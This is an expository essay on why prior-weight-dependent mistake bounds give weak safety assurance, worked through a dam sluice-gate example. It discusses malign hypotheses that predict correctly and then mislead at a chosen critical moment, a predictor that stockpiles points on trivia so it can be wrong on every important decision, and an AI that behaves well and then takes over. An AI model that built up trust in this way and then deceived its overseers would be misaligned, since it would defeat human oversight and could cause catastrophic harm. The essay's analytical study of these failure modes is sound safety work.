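# Why mistake bounds that depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis give little safety assurance

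## Prediction with many hypotheses, and what a prior weight is

A mistake bound is a proven upper limit on the number of errors a learning algorithm will make, however long it runs. Theorists have proved such bounds for algorithms that start with many candidate rules and shift weight towards the ones that predicted the data. The bound depends heavily on the correct rule's prior weight, which is its share of the total weight before any data came in. Some AI safety researchers have looked to these results as a way to build machines that provably behave like a careful person, apart from a limited number of mistakes.

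Suppose a program takes over the controls of a sluice gate on a dam, and someone proves that it will depart from what the human operator would have done at most 200 times, ever. That would be an excellent record for a spelling corrector. Whether it is safe at the dam depends on when the errors happen and how much damage each one does, and the proof limits only their number.

### Learning one answer at a time

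The proofs use a setting called online learning, where the learner works in rounds. In each round it receives a situation, makes a prediction, sees the right answer and updates. The computer scientist Nick Littlestone gave the standard version in 1987, and *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes it as a game against an adversary. The adversary picks the situations in whatever order causes the most mistakes, but has to answer all of them according to one fixed rule from a class that both players have agreed on. The learner has a mistake bound of M if no adversary, using any rule in the class, can force more than M wrong predictions.

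The adversary is there so that nobody has to assume tomorrow will resemble yesterday. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this the main attraction in his essay *Online guarantees and AI control*. He compares two kinds of promise. A batch guarantee covers new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, and he thinks it more or less impossible to use rigorously in practice, because data that people collect after training will normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee covers any sequence at all: over the whole sequence, the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. (He also doubts that such a guarantee would be enough by itself for most attempts to control an AI.)

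A hypothesis, in what follows, is one candidate rule for predicting what will happen next, or what some person would do next. It may name a single outcome or give probabilities. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The letter w on its own stands for the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. After some data, each hypothesis has a posterior weight, which Bayes' rule supplies. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the rule as a step that the learner repeats every round: multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. In symbols, if $x_t$ is the outcome of round $t$ and $p_i(x_t)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave it,

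$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\,p_i(x_t)}{\sum_j w_t(j)\,p_j(x_t)}$$

### Four hypotheses about a sluice gate

In the dam example, before the program controls anything, the operator either leaves the gate shut or opens it each hour, and the program tries to predict which. It has four hypotheses. *Coin* gives each choice probability one half. *Shut* predicts that the operator always leaves the gate shut, and *Open* that she always opens it. *Switch* predicts "shut" for the first 999 hours and "open" from hour 1,000 on. Shut is the correct hypothesis, so w is 1/4. In the first three hours the operator leaves the gate shut.

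| | Prior weight | After hour 1 | After hour 2 | After hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| Shut | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Open | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| Average probability of "shut" for the next hour | 5/8 | 4/5 | 7/8 | 13/14 |

In the first update, Coin's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4 because it gave "shut" a probability of 1/2. Shut and Switch both gave it probability 1, so they keep their weights of 1/4 and 1/8. Open gave it probability 0, so its weight becomes 0 and stays there. The remaining weights sum to 5/8, and dividing each by 5/8 gives the second column of numbers.

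The bottom row is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weight. A top-hypothesis predictor (also called MAP, for "maximum a posteriori") follows only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Here it would follow Coin at the start and Shut from the second hour's data onwards, with a tie in between. The two designs have very different mistake bounds, and explaining why requires a proof.

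Coin's weight relative to Shut halves every hour. Shut has exactly twice the weight of Switch in every column, and still will after 999 hours, because Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only when they disagreed about what happened. By then Coin has almost no weight, while Shut has about 2/3 and Switch about 1/3. The mixture therefore gives an open gate a probability of about 1/3 in hour 1,000, even though the gate stayed shut for the first 999 hours. That probability comes from the prior, and if Switch had begun with 1/4 and Shut with 1/8, the mixture would have forecast "open" for hour 1,000.

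Sterkenburg gives an encouraging general theorem. If the correct hypothesis is in the class, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones. They converge in this example too, because the operator leaves the gate shut at hour 1,000, which rules out Switch. But the theorem gives no time by which the predictions must converge, and here they converge only after hour 1,000, the only hour in doubt.

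### Simplicity priors

The weights in the table are arbitrary. We can assign weights to four hypotheses by hand, but a learner that considers every program a computer could run needs a rule. The usual rule is a simplicity prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$. Here K is the hypothesis's description length, the number of bits in the shortest way to write it in some fixed programming language. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis of 10 bits gets about a thousandth, one of 20 bits about a millionth, and one of 100 bits about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

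The sluice example fits the recipe if Coin, Shut, Open and Switch have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a machine reading one bit at a time can always tell where a code ends. If the bits are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, they spell out Coin's code with probability 1/2, Shut's with probability 1/4, and Open's and Switch's with probability 1/8 each. In general, the prior weight of a hypothesis can be thought of as the probability that random bits spell out its code. A sequence of bits can begin with at most one of the codes, so the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

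Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor of this kind in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes the Solomonoff prior as the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ times ν, which is the Bayesian mixture with every computable rule included. No computer can run the full version. Sterkenburg retells the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for any computable predictor one can compute a sequence that defeats it, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave probability at most one half.

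The weights are tiny because there are so many hypotheses, not because the prior favours short programs. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a thousandth of the total weight. However a designer spreads the weight over all $2^{100}$ rules that a string of 100 bits can express, the average rule gets no more than $2^{-100}$. The designer can favour some rules over others, but would already have to know a good deal about the correct rule to favour it in particular.

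The choice of programming language also changes w, sometimes a lot. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. For nearly any task, the shortest program in this language is an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, plus a command to run it. The language therefore adds a fixed number of bits, whatever the task. The invariance theorem generalizes this idea: changing the language changes description lengths by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, description lengths in two languages can differ by any amount. A statement like "the correct hypothesis has weight $2^{-K}$" therefore depends on the language, and nobody has a convincing account of which language to pick.

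### Copying a person

So far the program has only watched. In imitation learning it also acts, and it tries to act as a particular person would. The person or policy it copies is called the demonstrator, and each hypothesis is now a guess at the demonstrator's whole way of behaving. This is difficult because the program's actions change what happens next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, observe that earlier formal work avoided this difficulty by assuming that the world restarts, as it would for a learner driver who got a new car after each crash. Their own example of a world that doesn't restart is a sales representative writing to potential clients, where nobody can undo the damage an odd email does to a relationship. They prove their results for worlds that never restart, even during training.

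The imitator can hand a decision back to the demonstrator, which is called a query. Queries are its only evidence about the demonstrator, so it uses Bayes' rule to update its posterior weights only on those steps. In pure prediction, the right answer is revealed after every round, so a hypothesis that predicted badly loses weight immediately. But if the imitator acts for itself in hour 1,000 and opens the gate, the water comes through and the weights of Shut and Switch don't change.

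Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary travel agency that has three clients. Whenever a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. She answers partly at random because clients like variety. A hypothesis about her consists of twelve probabilities, four per client, each of them 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses. If all of them start with equal weight, the correct one has a prior weight of about $2^{-19}$, even though the demonstrator only answers twelve questions with fixed odds.

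All of this requires the correct hypothesis to be in the class, so that w is greater than zero, an assumption called realizability. If w is zero, the bounds that depend on 1/w or its logarithm become infinite and guarantee nothing. Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many realistic settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the paper, gives a partial answer. A learner that models the whole world has the problem of being part of what it models, whereas an imitator only has to be bigger than the demonstrator. That removes one obstacle to realizability, but the programmers still have to find a class wide enough to include a correct model of a human.

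### Catastrophes and malign hypotheses

A mistake bound sums errors, which makes sense when they are roughly comparable. In 2016, Christiano proposed treating catastrophes separately, and defined them as events so bad that people are unwilling to let them happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

He made this precise by imagining a judge who reads the record of what the agent observed and did. The judge should mark the record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, of a kind people have a right to expect it to handle. The first condition is needed because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does, so no agent could pass if the judge looked only at outcomes. One catastrophic record in real use counts as immediate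 failure. An algorithm therefore gets two scores, its probability of ever causing a catastrophe and its total reward if it causes none, and no amount of reward makes up for the probability of catastrophe. Opening the sluice gate once, above a town, with the reservoir full, would be a catastrophe in this sense, but it would add only one to the count that a mistake bound limits.

A malign hypothesis predicts correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts wrongly in order to cause harm. Switch makes the same pattern of predictions, but as it stands it is only a wrong rule that changes at a fixed time. It would be malign if something had picked hour 1,000 because the reservoir would be full by then.

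Each of the travel agency's hypotheses is a list of twelve numbers that stay the same every night, so none of them can behave well for a year and then start to mislead. The class of all programs includes hypotheses that can. Xu asks which programs would predict what a certain person types next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth and reads off the typing, and a third does the same with the entire universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons for simulating ours, and outputs what they report. If those inhabitants want something from our world, they could report accurately for as long as the program needs to gain posterior weight and then, when an important decision comes up, report whatever suits them. In Xu's account, this plan comes from agents who arise in the simulated world, so nobody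 has to write it into the program.

A hypothesis class wide enough to include a faithful model of a human demonstrator must include programs that model thinking agents, and these programs may model agents other than the demonstrator. It is hard to see how a class of all programs could exclude such programs. This is a problem because realizability pushes designers towards these wide classes.

Whether malign hypotheses matter depends on their weight relative to that of the correct model. In the discussion under the 2021 post, Christiano asked about the probability of treachery relative to that of the correct model. If m is the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and w is the prior weight of the correct model, this is the ratio m/w. Its size for realistic classes is in dispute. In the dam example, if Switch counts as malign, the ratio starts at 1/2 and is still 1/2 after 999 hours of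 watching.

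## How the number of mistakes depends on the prior weight of the correct hypothesis

### Majority vote among fixed rules

Suppose the dam operator always opens the gate when the water has reached a certain mark on the gauge, and otherwise leaves it shut. The gauge has 1,024 marks, so there are 1,024 hypotheses about which mark she uses. They all start with equal weight, so w is 1/1,024. Each hour the learner reads the gauge and predicts whether she will open the gate.

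One way to predict is by majority vote. The learner adds up the weight of the hypotheses that predict "open" and the weight of those that predict "shut", and goes with the heavier side. If that turns out wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and the learner discards them. The total weight starts at 1, so after M mistakes at most $2^{-M}$ is left. But the correct hypothesis never makes a wrong prediction, so it keeps its weight, and the total cannot fall below w. Therefore

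$$w \le 2^{-M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

For the 1,024 marks, this gives at most 10 mistakes, regardless of the order of the water levels or the number of years. Doubling the number of marks would raise the bound by one.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) traces this kind of vote to Barzdin and Freivalds, who in 1972 already had a variation for infinitely many hypotheses. An infinite list can't give every hypothesis the same weight, but it can give later ones less. If the i-th hypothesis is correct, the number of mistakes is then only slightly more than $\log_2 i$. For a simplicity prior, the lecture slides *Online learning* (Blum, 2025) give a bound of one mistake per bit of the correct rule's description.

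An adversary can force all 10 mistakes in the gauge example. It sends a water level that splits the surviving marks in half, waits for the prediction, and has the operator do the opposite. Other classes of the same size can be much easier. If each of the 1,024 rules opens the gate on only one day, and that day is different for every rule, a majority vote predicts "shut" until the gate first opens, and that one mistake identifies the rule. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) restates the general result that the best achievable mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is never more than $\log_2$ of the number of hypotheses and can be well below it.

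All this assumes that one hypothesis is never wrong. Without that assumption, the learner could eventually discard every hypothesis. Littlestone and Warmuth instead reduce a hypothesis's weight after an error. Suppose that whenever the weighted vote is wrong, the learner halves the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake then removes at least a quarter of the total weight, while a hypothesis that starts with weight w and errs m times still has at least $w \cdot 2^{-m}$. Together, these facts limit the learner to about $2.4\,(m + \log_2(1/w))$ mistakes. Blum remarks that this is not so good if the best hypothesis is wrong 20 percent of the time, since the limit then allows the learner to be wrong 48 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Randomizing the vote brings the learner's error rate much closer to that of the best hypothesis. With or without randomizing, the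 limit depends on w only through its logarithm, but it now grows with m, so there may be no lifetime limit on the number of mistakes.

### Hypotheses that give probabilities

People seldom act by fixed rules. The travel agent in the example from Cohen and colleagues answers partly at random, and no answer can rule out a hypothesis that gives every answer some probability. Counting mistakes also makes less sense when choices are random, because even someone who knew that the operator chose by tossing a fair coin every hour would mispredict about half of her choices. A proof can instead limit the distance between the learner's probabilities and the correct ones.

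The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the correct hypothesis gives to outcome x in some round, and $\xi(x)$ the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives it. The divergence for that round is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct hypothesis's probability to the mixture's, with outcomes drawn from the correct hypothesis. It is zero when the two forecasts agree. If the operator decides by tossing a fair coin and the mixture gives "shut" a probability of 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02. At 0.9 it is about 0.51, and it grows without limit as the mixture approaches certainty.

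The proof that Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, sets out needs only one fact about the mixture. One term in its weighted sum is w times the correct hypothesis, and the other terms cannot be negative. So for every possible sequence of outcomes,

$$\xi(x_1 \ldots x_n) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(x_1 \ldots x_n).$$

It follows that the ratio $\mu/\xi$ for a whole sequence is at most 1/w, and its logarithm at most $\ln(1/w)$. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities in its rounds, so the logarithm of the ratio for the sequence is the sum of the logarithms for the rounds. Averaging over sequences drawn from the correct hypothesis gives

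$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_1 \ldots x_n)}{\xi(x_1 \ldots x_n)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The limit does not depend on the number of rounds, n, so it holds however long the learner runs. With a simplicity prior, the limit is K ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of the correct hypothesis's description.

The first bound follows from this one. Suppose that the correct hypothesis is a fixed rule and that the learner predicts whichever outcome has the higher probability under the mixture. When the learner errs, the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so the divergence in that round was at least ln 2. Since the total divergence is at most $\ln(1/w)$, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. Hutter also shows that no predictor can improve on this bound in general. If the class contains every possible sequence of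 n bits, then for any deterministic predictor, the class contains a sequence on which all n predictions are wrong.

In the earlier dam example with four hypotheses, Shut is correct and its prior weight w is 1/4, so the limit on the divergence is ln 4, about 1.386.

| Hour | Mixture's probability of "shut" | Divergence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
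| 3 | 7/8 | 0.134 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 13/14 | 0.074 | 0.901 |
| 5 to 999 | 25/26, rising towards 1 | 0.080 in all | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1.386 |
| Later | practically 1 | practically 0 | 1.386 |

The mixture uses the entire allowance, 29 percent of it in hour 1,000, when Switch's prediction first differs from Shut's.

KL divergence is hard to picture, but one can translate the limit into more familiar terms. The squared difference between the two forecasts is never more than the divergence, so the squared differences also sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$ on average. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, derive from this that the mixture's probability for an outcome is off by more than ε in at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, on average. For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and an ε of one tenth, that allows 693 rounds. (With fixed rules the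 same class allowed only 10 mistakes.)

Hutter also shows that if someone who knows the correct hypothesis makes E wrong predictions on average, the mixture makes at most $2\ln(1/w) + 2\sqrt{E \ln(1/w)}$ more. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is about 180 extra errors when E is 1,000 and about 1,680 when E is 100,000. The excess shrinks as a share of all errors, but the bound on it grows without limit in a noisy world that goes on forever.

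The theorem goes back to Solomonoff, who for years could not prove that his method predicted well. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalls that the breakthrough came after he reviewed a paper by David Willis in 1968. Willis had shown that the ratio of the correct probability to the estimated one approaches 1 on average, though individual ratios could still be far off. Solomonoff strengthened this into a bound on the expected sum of squared differences between the two probabilities, which he published in 1978. Hutter later extended the result from bits to any finite set of outcomes, and in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* he added bounds on the number of errors.

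### Following only the top hypothesis

Averaging over every hypothesis takes a lot of computation, so a predictor might instead follow only the top-ranked hypothesis that hasn't been ruled out. If the hypotheses are fixed rules, each mistake rules out the one the predictor was following. That hypothesis ranked at least as high as the correct one, so its prior weight was at least w, the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. The prior weights sum to at most 1, so at most 1/w − 1 wrong hypotheses can have weight w or more, and the predictor makes at most 1/w − 1 mistakes.

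On the gauge, the learner can make that many mistakes. Suppose it always follows the lowest mark that fits the data so far, perhaps because lower marks have very slightly more weight. The operator opens the gate only at mark 1,024, and the water rises one mark an hour. At mark 1 the learner predicts "open" and is wrong, so it moves to the hypothesis for mark 2 just as the water reaches that mark. This continues for 1,023 hours, and the learner is wrong every hour. A majority vote over the same hours predicts "shut" almost throughout, because only one surviving hypothesis at a time predicts "open". It can err only at mark 1,023, when two hypotheses are left and the vote is tied. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives the same worst case, the size of the class minus one, for any learner that follows some hypothesis consistent with the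 data.

If the correct hypothesis has a K-bit description, the vote makes at most K mistakes and the top-hypothesis predictor makes at most $2^K - 1$. For a 20-bit description, these limits are 20 and more than a million.

Poland and Hutter prove the corresponding result for hypotheses that give probabilities. The total squared error is still finite, but its bound is now a constant times 1/w, with constants from 2 to 32 for different versions of the predictor. To show that 1/w is unavoidable, they use a class that could be a family of Switches. One hypothesis predicts "open" from hour 1 on, the next from hour 2 on, and so on, while the correct one always predicts "shut". All N hypotheses have equal weight. Their predictor compares the best single explanation of the data followed by "shut" with the best single explanation of the data followed by "open". These are equally good, so it gives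 each outcome a probability of 1/2 every hour until the data have ruled out every Switch. Its total squared error is (N − 1)/2, which for 1,024 hypotheses is 511.5, while the mixture's is below 7.

Poland and Hutter conclude that for large classes 1/w is too large to be relevant in practice, but their second example suggests a less pessimistic reading. In it, the operator tosses a fair coin, and the rival hypotheses are coins with various small biases. The total error is again of order 1/w, but it builds up from tiny errors over an enormous number of rounds. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, a paper on such coin-tossing classes, the expected squared error in round n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n even when the total is huge. Poland and Hutter call this case tolerable and the first one critical. They doubt that cumulative error is the right measure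 of how fast a predictor learns, and that doubt also applies to the mixture's total error.

Even a predictor that averages over hypotheses can lose the logarithmic dependence on w if it averages inexactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total logarithmic loss, on sequences drawn from the prior, averages only η bits more than the mixture's. They prove that on data from one particular hypothesis, the extra squared error can be as large as a constant times η/w. This can happen when the correct hypothesis makes an opening stretch of data certain but the mixture gives it a probability of only about w. Replacing the mixture's next several thousand forecasts after that stretch with coin tosses hardly changes the average loss, because the stretch almost never occurs in sequences drawn from the prior. If w is one in a million and η is a hundredth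 of a bit, this change can spoil about 10,000 forecasts, and the predictor will make all of them when the data come from the correct hypothesis.

The extra error is only of order η when averaged over hypotheses drawn from the prior. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why learned predictors do well on average and badly in rare environments. The average gives little assurance to someone who needs the predictor to do well on one particular hypothesis of tiny weight, such as the correct model of a particular person.

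### Scoring hypotheses and trying them

The logarithm also depends on what the learner finds out after each round. In the examples so far, the learner could use each answer to score every hypothesis, including hundreds it was never going to follow. Christiano's essay on online guarantees describes the difference this makes to regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in the class. Regret grows with the logarithm of the size of the class if the learner can score every hypothesis on every step, but in proportion to the size if it has to try a hypothesis to find out how good it is.

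Suppose a spillway valve has 1,024 settings, only one of which is right, and the learner has one hypothesis for each. If an engineer announces the right setting after each attempt, the learner makes at most one mistake. If the learner finds out only that its own choice was wrong, it can rule out only that setting, and it may fail 1,023 times before it succeeds. If it tries the settings in random order, it fails about 512 times on average. Voting doesn't help, because each setting has only a tiny share of the weight, and a failure removes only that share.

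Blum gives the general version for repeated choices, such as which road to take to work. If a driver hears a traffic report for all n roads every evening, her total travel time can be nearly as low as if she had always taken the best road, with a gap that depends on log n. If she learns only the travel time on the road she took, the log n becomes a multiple of n. With equal weights, n is 1/w, so the driver without a traffic report is in much the same position as the top-hypothesis predictor.

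This favours imitation over trial and error, at least mathematically. Every hypothesis about a demonstrator assigns a probability to her next action, so observing that action tests all of them. Cohen and colleagues rely on this kind of feedback when their imitator queries the demonstrator. One observation can't test every hypothesis about which long-term plan would manage the reservoir best, because nobody sees how the plans not chosen would have turned out.

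### What a limit on the total leaves open

Every bound so far limits a sum over the learner's whole run, and the proofs work the same way whether the errors come early or late. Poland and Hutter warn that a bound on the sum doesn't determine how fast the errors approach zero, because they need not shrink steadily. Hour 1,000 in the table above is a small example. Solomonoff reads more into the theorem in a lecture on its history, where he says that the errors in individual probabilities have to approach zero faster than 1/n.

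*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* is about the errors still to come. After any amount of data, the proof can be restarted with the posterior weight of the correct hypothesis in place of w. Shut's posterior weight is about 2/3 after 999 hours, so at most ln(3/2), or 0.405, of divergence remains, and hour 1,000 uses exactly that amount. But to treat this bound as a warning or an all-clear, one would have to know that Shut is the correct hypothesis, in which case no learner would be needed.

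If Shut and Switch swap prior weights, w is 1/8 and a learner that predicts the likelier outcome can make at most three mistakes. It makes only one, in hour 1,000. Christiano gives a more pointed example of a predictor that saves its errors for when they matter most.

The number of errors also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Hutter has a version of the bound for unequal losses, in which carrying an umbrella on a sunny day has a loss of 0.1 and wearing sunglasses in the rain has a loss of 1. Every loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible loss sets the unit. If someone who knew the correct hypothesis would lose nothing, the mixture loses at most $2\ln(1/w)$ of these units in total. For the 1,024 hypotheses that is 13.9. If the worst possible loss is a flooded town, the bound therefore permits a total loss equal to thirteen flooded towns. The theorem also assumes that the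 learner's decisions have no effect on what happens next. This is reasonable for carrying an umbrella but false for operating a sluice gate, which changes later water levels.

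## Why a small number of mistakes can include a catastrophe

### Saving up errors

In his 2015 essay *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano describes a predictor that gets every important prediction wrong but still meets its guarantee of doing about as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out. His only other assumption is that the predictor is far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. It gains a point each time it predicts the detail well, and it uses up a point to make a completely wrong prediction when people rely on it for an important decision. As long as it gains more points than there are important decisions, it can be wrong on all of them.

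Suppose that every hour the predictor at the dam forecasts what the operator will do with the gate and whether the last digit of the water level in her log will be odd or even. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, a person who knew the operator well might forecast the gate perfectly but would get only about half of the odd-or-even forecasts right, or 4,380. The predictor gets all of them right. If the reservoir is dangerously full for 12 hours in the year, the predictor can be wrong about the gate in all 12 and still finish about 4,368 correct forecasts ahead of the person.

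Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural for a predictor and feels that nobody should have to design around it. He proposes a higher standard of comparison. A person working with the predictor could easily beat the predictor alone by accepting its forecasts of the digits and using ordinary human judgement whenever the reservoir is full. So he defines a class of elaborations on the predictor, such as all the strategies that people could carry out while consulting it, and requires the predictor to do nearly as well as the best of them. At the dam, the best team of person and predictor gets all 17,520 forecasts right. The predictor's points for the digits no longer help it, because the team gets the digits right too, and it is now 12 forecasts behind.

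But "nearly as well" still allows 12 errors. If the class contains a million team strategies with equal weight, a bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ allows about 20 mistakes. The remedy removes the surplus that the predictor gained on trivial decisions, but not the mistakes that the prior weight allows. It also works only if some strategy in the class can tell which decisions are important and get them right without the predictor, so it helps least with decisions that people can't judge for themselves. Christiano himself calls the remedy "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

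In the same essay, Christiano distinguishes two guarantees for an agent whose choices affect its own payoff. One holds the payoff function of each round fixed, and the other lets it depend on what the agent does in that round. Both compare the agent with the best algorithm on a fixed sequence of inputs. If the program floods the valley in hour 1,000, all its later inputs come from a flooded valley, and the comparison algorithm is scored on those same inputs. The flood therefore adds only one hour's loss to the program's regret, because the comparison leaves out the later hours in which the town would still have existed.

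### A hundred bits at a time

A predictor doesn't need a surplus of trivia to fail repeatedly when it matters. A small enough w will do.

Suppose the operator follows a fixed rule whose description length K is one million bits. The mixture is usually scored by log loss, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits in each round, where p is the probability it gave to the right action. For a fixed rule, this equals the KL divergence in bits, so if w is the rule's prior weight, the mixture's total loss over all rounds is at most $\log_2(1/w)$, or one million bits.

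Suppose that in some critical hour malign hypotheses hold $2^{100}$ times the weight of the correct one, and no other hypothesis has significant weight. The mixture gives the right action a probability of about $2^{-100}$, or one in $10^{30}$, so a program that acts on that forecast will take the wrong action. This failure uses 100 bits of the proven allowance, which is enough for 10,000 such failures. If the malign hypotheses themselves give the right action a one-in-a-million chance, each failure uses only 20 bits, and the allowance is enough for 50,000.

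It isn't obvious that any set of hypotheses could use the allowance this way, because each failure exposes the hypotheses that caused it and Bayes' rule removes them. The malign hypotheses have to come in groups that take turns, with each group far heavier than everything after it:

| Hypotheses | Total prior weight | When they predict wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | almost 1 | critical hour 1 |
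| Group 2 | about $2^{-100}$ | critical hour 2 |
| Group 3 | about $2^{-200}$ | critical hour 3 |
| … | … | … |
| Group 10,000 | about $2^{-999,900}$ | critical hour 10,000 |
| Correct hypothesis | $2^{-1,000,000}$ | never |

In critical hour 1, only Group 1 is wrong, but it has nearly all the weight, so the mixture fails. Once the operator's choice is known, Group 1's weight drops to zero. The remaining hypotheses have a total prior weight of $2^{-100}$, and nearly all of it belongs to Group 2, which has predicted every hour correctly so far. After the learner divides by the total, Group 2 has nearly all the weight, as Group 1 did before. Each failure cuts the surviving prior weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, and after 10,000 failures only the correct hypothesis is left. The total log loss is exactly one million bits. The mixture makes no mistakes between the critical hours, which may be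 years apart.

This is the worst case, and a real prior would probably allow fewer failures. Under a simplicity prior, short programs hold most of the weight, and no very short program imitates a human operator well. If the simplest malign hypotheses that can imitate her need 600,000 bits, the mixture uses about 600,000 bits of its allowance on ordinary learning before those hypotheses have the most weight. The rest of the allowance is enough for 4,000 failures at 100 bits each. It is unsettled whether malign hypotheses really outweigh the correct one by such factors, but the proof doesn't exclude it, and flooding a town would count as only one of the 4,000 failures.

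In another respect, the calculation understates how many mistakes the learner could make, because it assumes that somebody reveals the right action after every failure. That doesn't happen when an imitator acts on its own. Even when there are overseers, they may check only a sample of decisions. Christiano has pointed out that if they evaluate a random fraction x of the decisions, the usual bounds still hold on average, but the allowed regret is 1/x times as large. Checking one decision in a hundred would raise the allowed regret from a million bits to a hundred million.

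### Low stakes and high stakes

This is not much of a problem if every mistake does little harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour matters over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition rules out physical disasters, and it also requires that no AI system can corrupt its own training or take control of resources before retraining changes its behaviour.

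His formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions. The latency k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can use new training data. The third, ρ, is the largest difference that any one choice can make to expected utility, assuming that the system behaves well forever after. Since ρ includes all the later effects of a choice, a flooded valley now counts in full. The goal is to come within a constant times

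$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

of the total utility that an aligned system would have achieved.

Suppose a program makes a million decisions with a latency of ten, and each can do at most one dollar of damage. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives a bound of $10,000, or one cent per decision. If a single decision can do a billion dollars of damage, the bound becomes ten trillion dollars, which allows 10,000 such disasters. Christiano himself says the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

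This suggests fitting the dam's gate with a mechanical brake. If the brake lets the gate move only one centimetre an hour, the operator has days to notice a mistake and correct the program, so a bound of a few hundred errors becomes quite reassuring. But Christiano doesn't think that low stakes make AI harmless. Even with such brakes everywhere, things could still get worse through many small steps, none of which people understood. He studies the low-stakes case because it separates the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of rare failures. The full problem then divides approximately into the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes. He says he knows how to define the first part but not quite how to formulate the second.

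In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, argues that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. He concludes that such a system has to get things right every time or almost every time. The interviewer asks whether an AI that seems to have learned to behave well and then quickly takes over is a failure of human oversight or a single catastrophic mistake. Ziegler thinks it is a mix, but mainly a problem of high stakes.

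### Making the mistakes in simulation

One response is to let the learner make its mistakes where they do no harm. Christiano described a way to do this in *Learning with catastrophes* (written in 2016, reposted in 2019), using the judge from his definition of a catastrophe. The agent acts in episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It can't consult the judge during a real episode because nobody has time to review each action. But the judge can also read records of hypothetical episodes, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world.

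Before every real episode, the designers "harden" the agent:

1. They search over all possible environments and run the agent in each one.
2. If some environment leads to a catastrophic record, they add that record to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.

The procedure stops only when no environment leads to a catastrophe, so the coming real episode can't lead to one either. Christiano says it is easy to prove that the procedure does stop, provided the agent's learning algorithm is competent. The algorithm's online guarantee holds even for episodes deliberately chosen to make the algorithm fail. He assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. On every record the search adds, the agent got −1 where this policy would have got at least 0, so each addition puts the agent at least one unit further behind the policy. The guarantee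 limits how far behind the agent can fall. Christiano puts the number of additions at no more than the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

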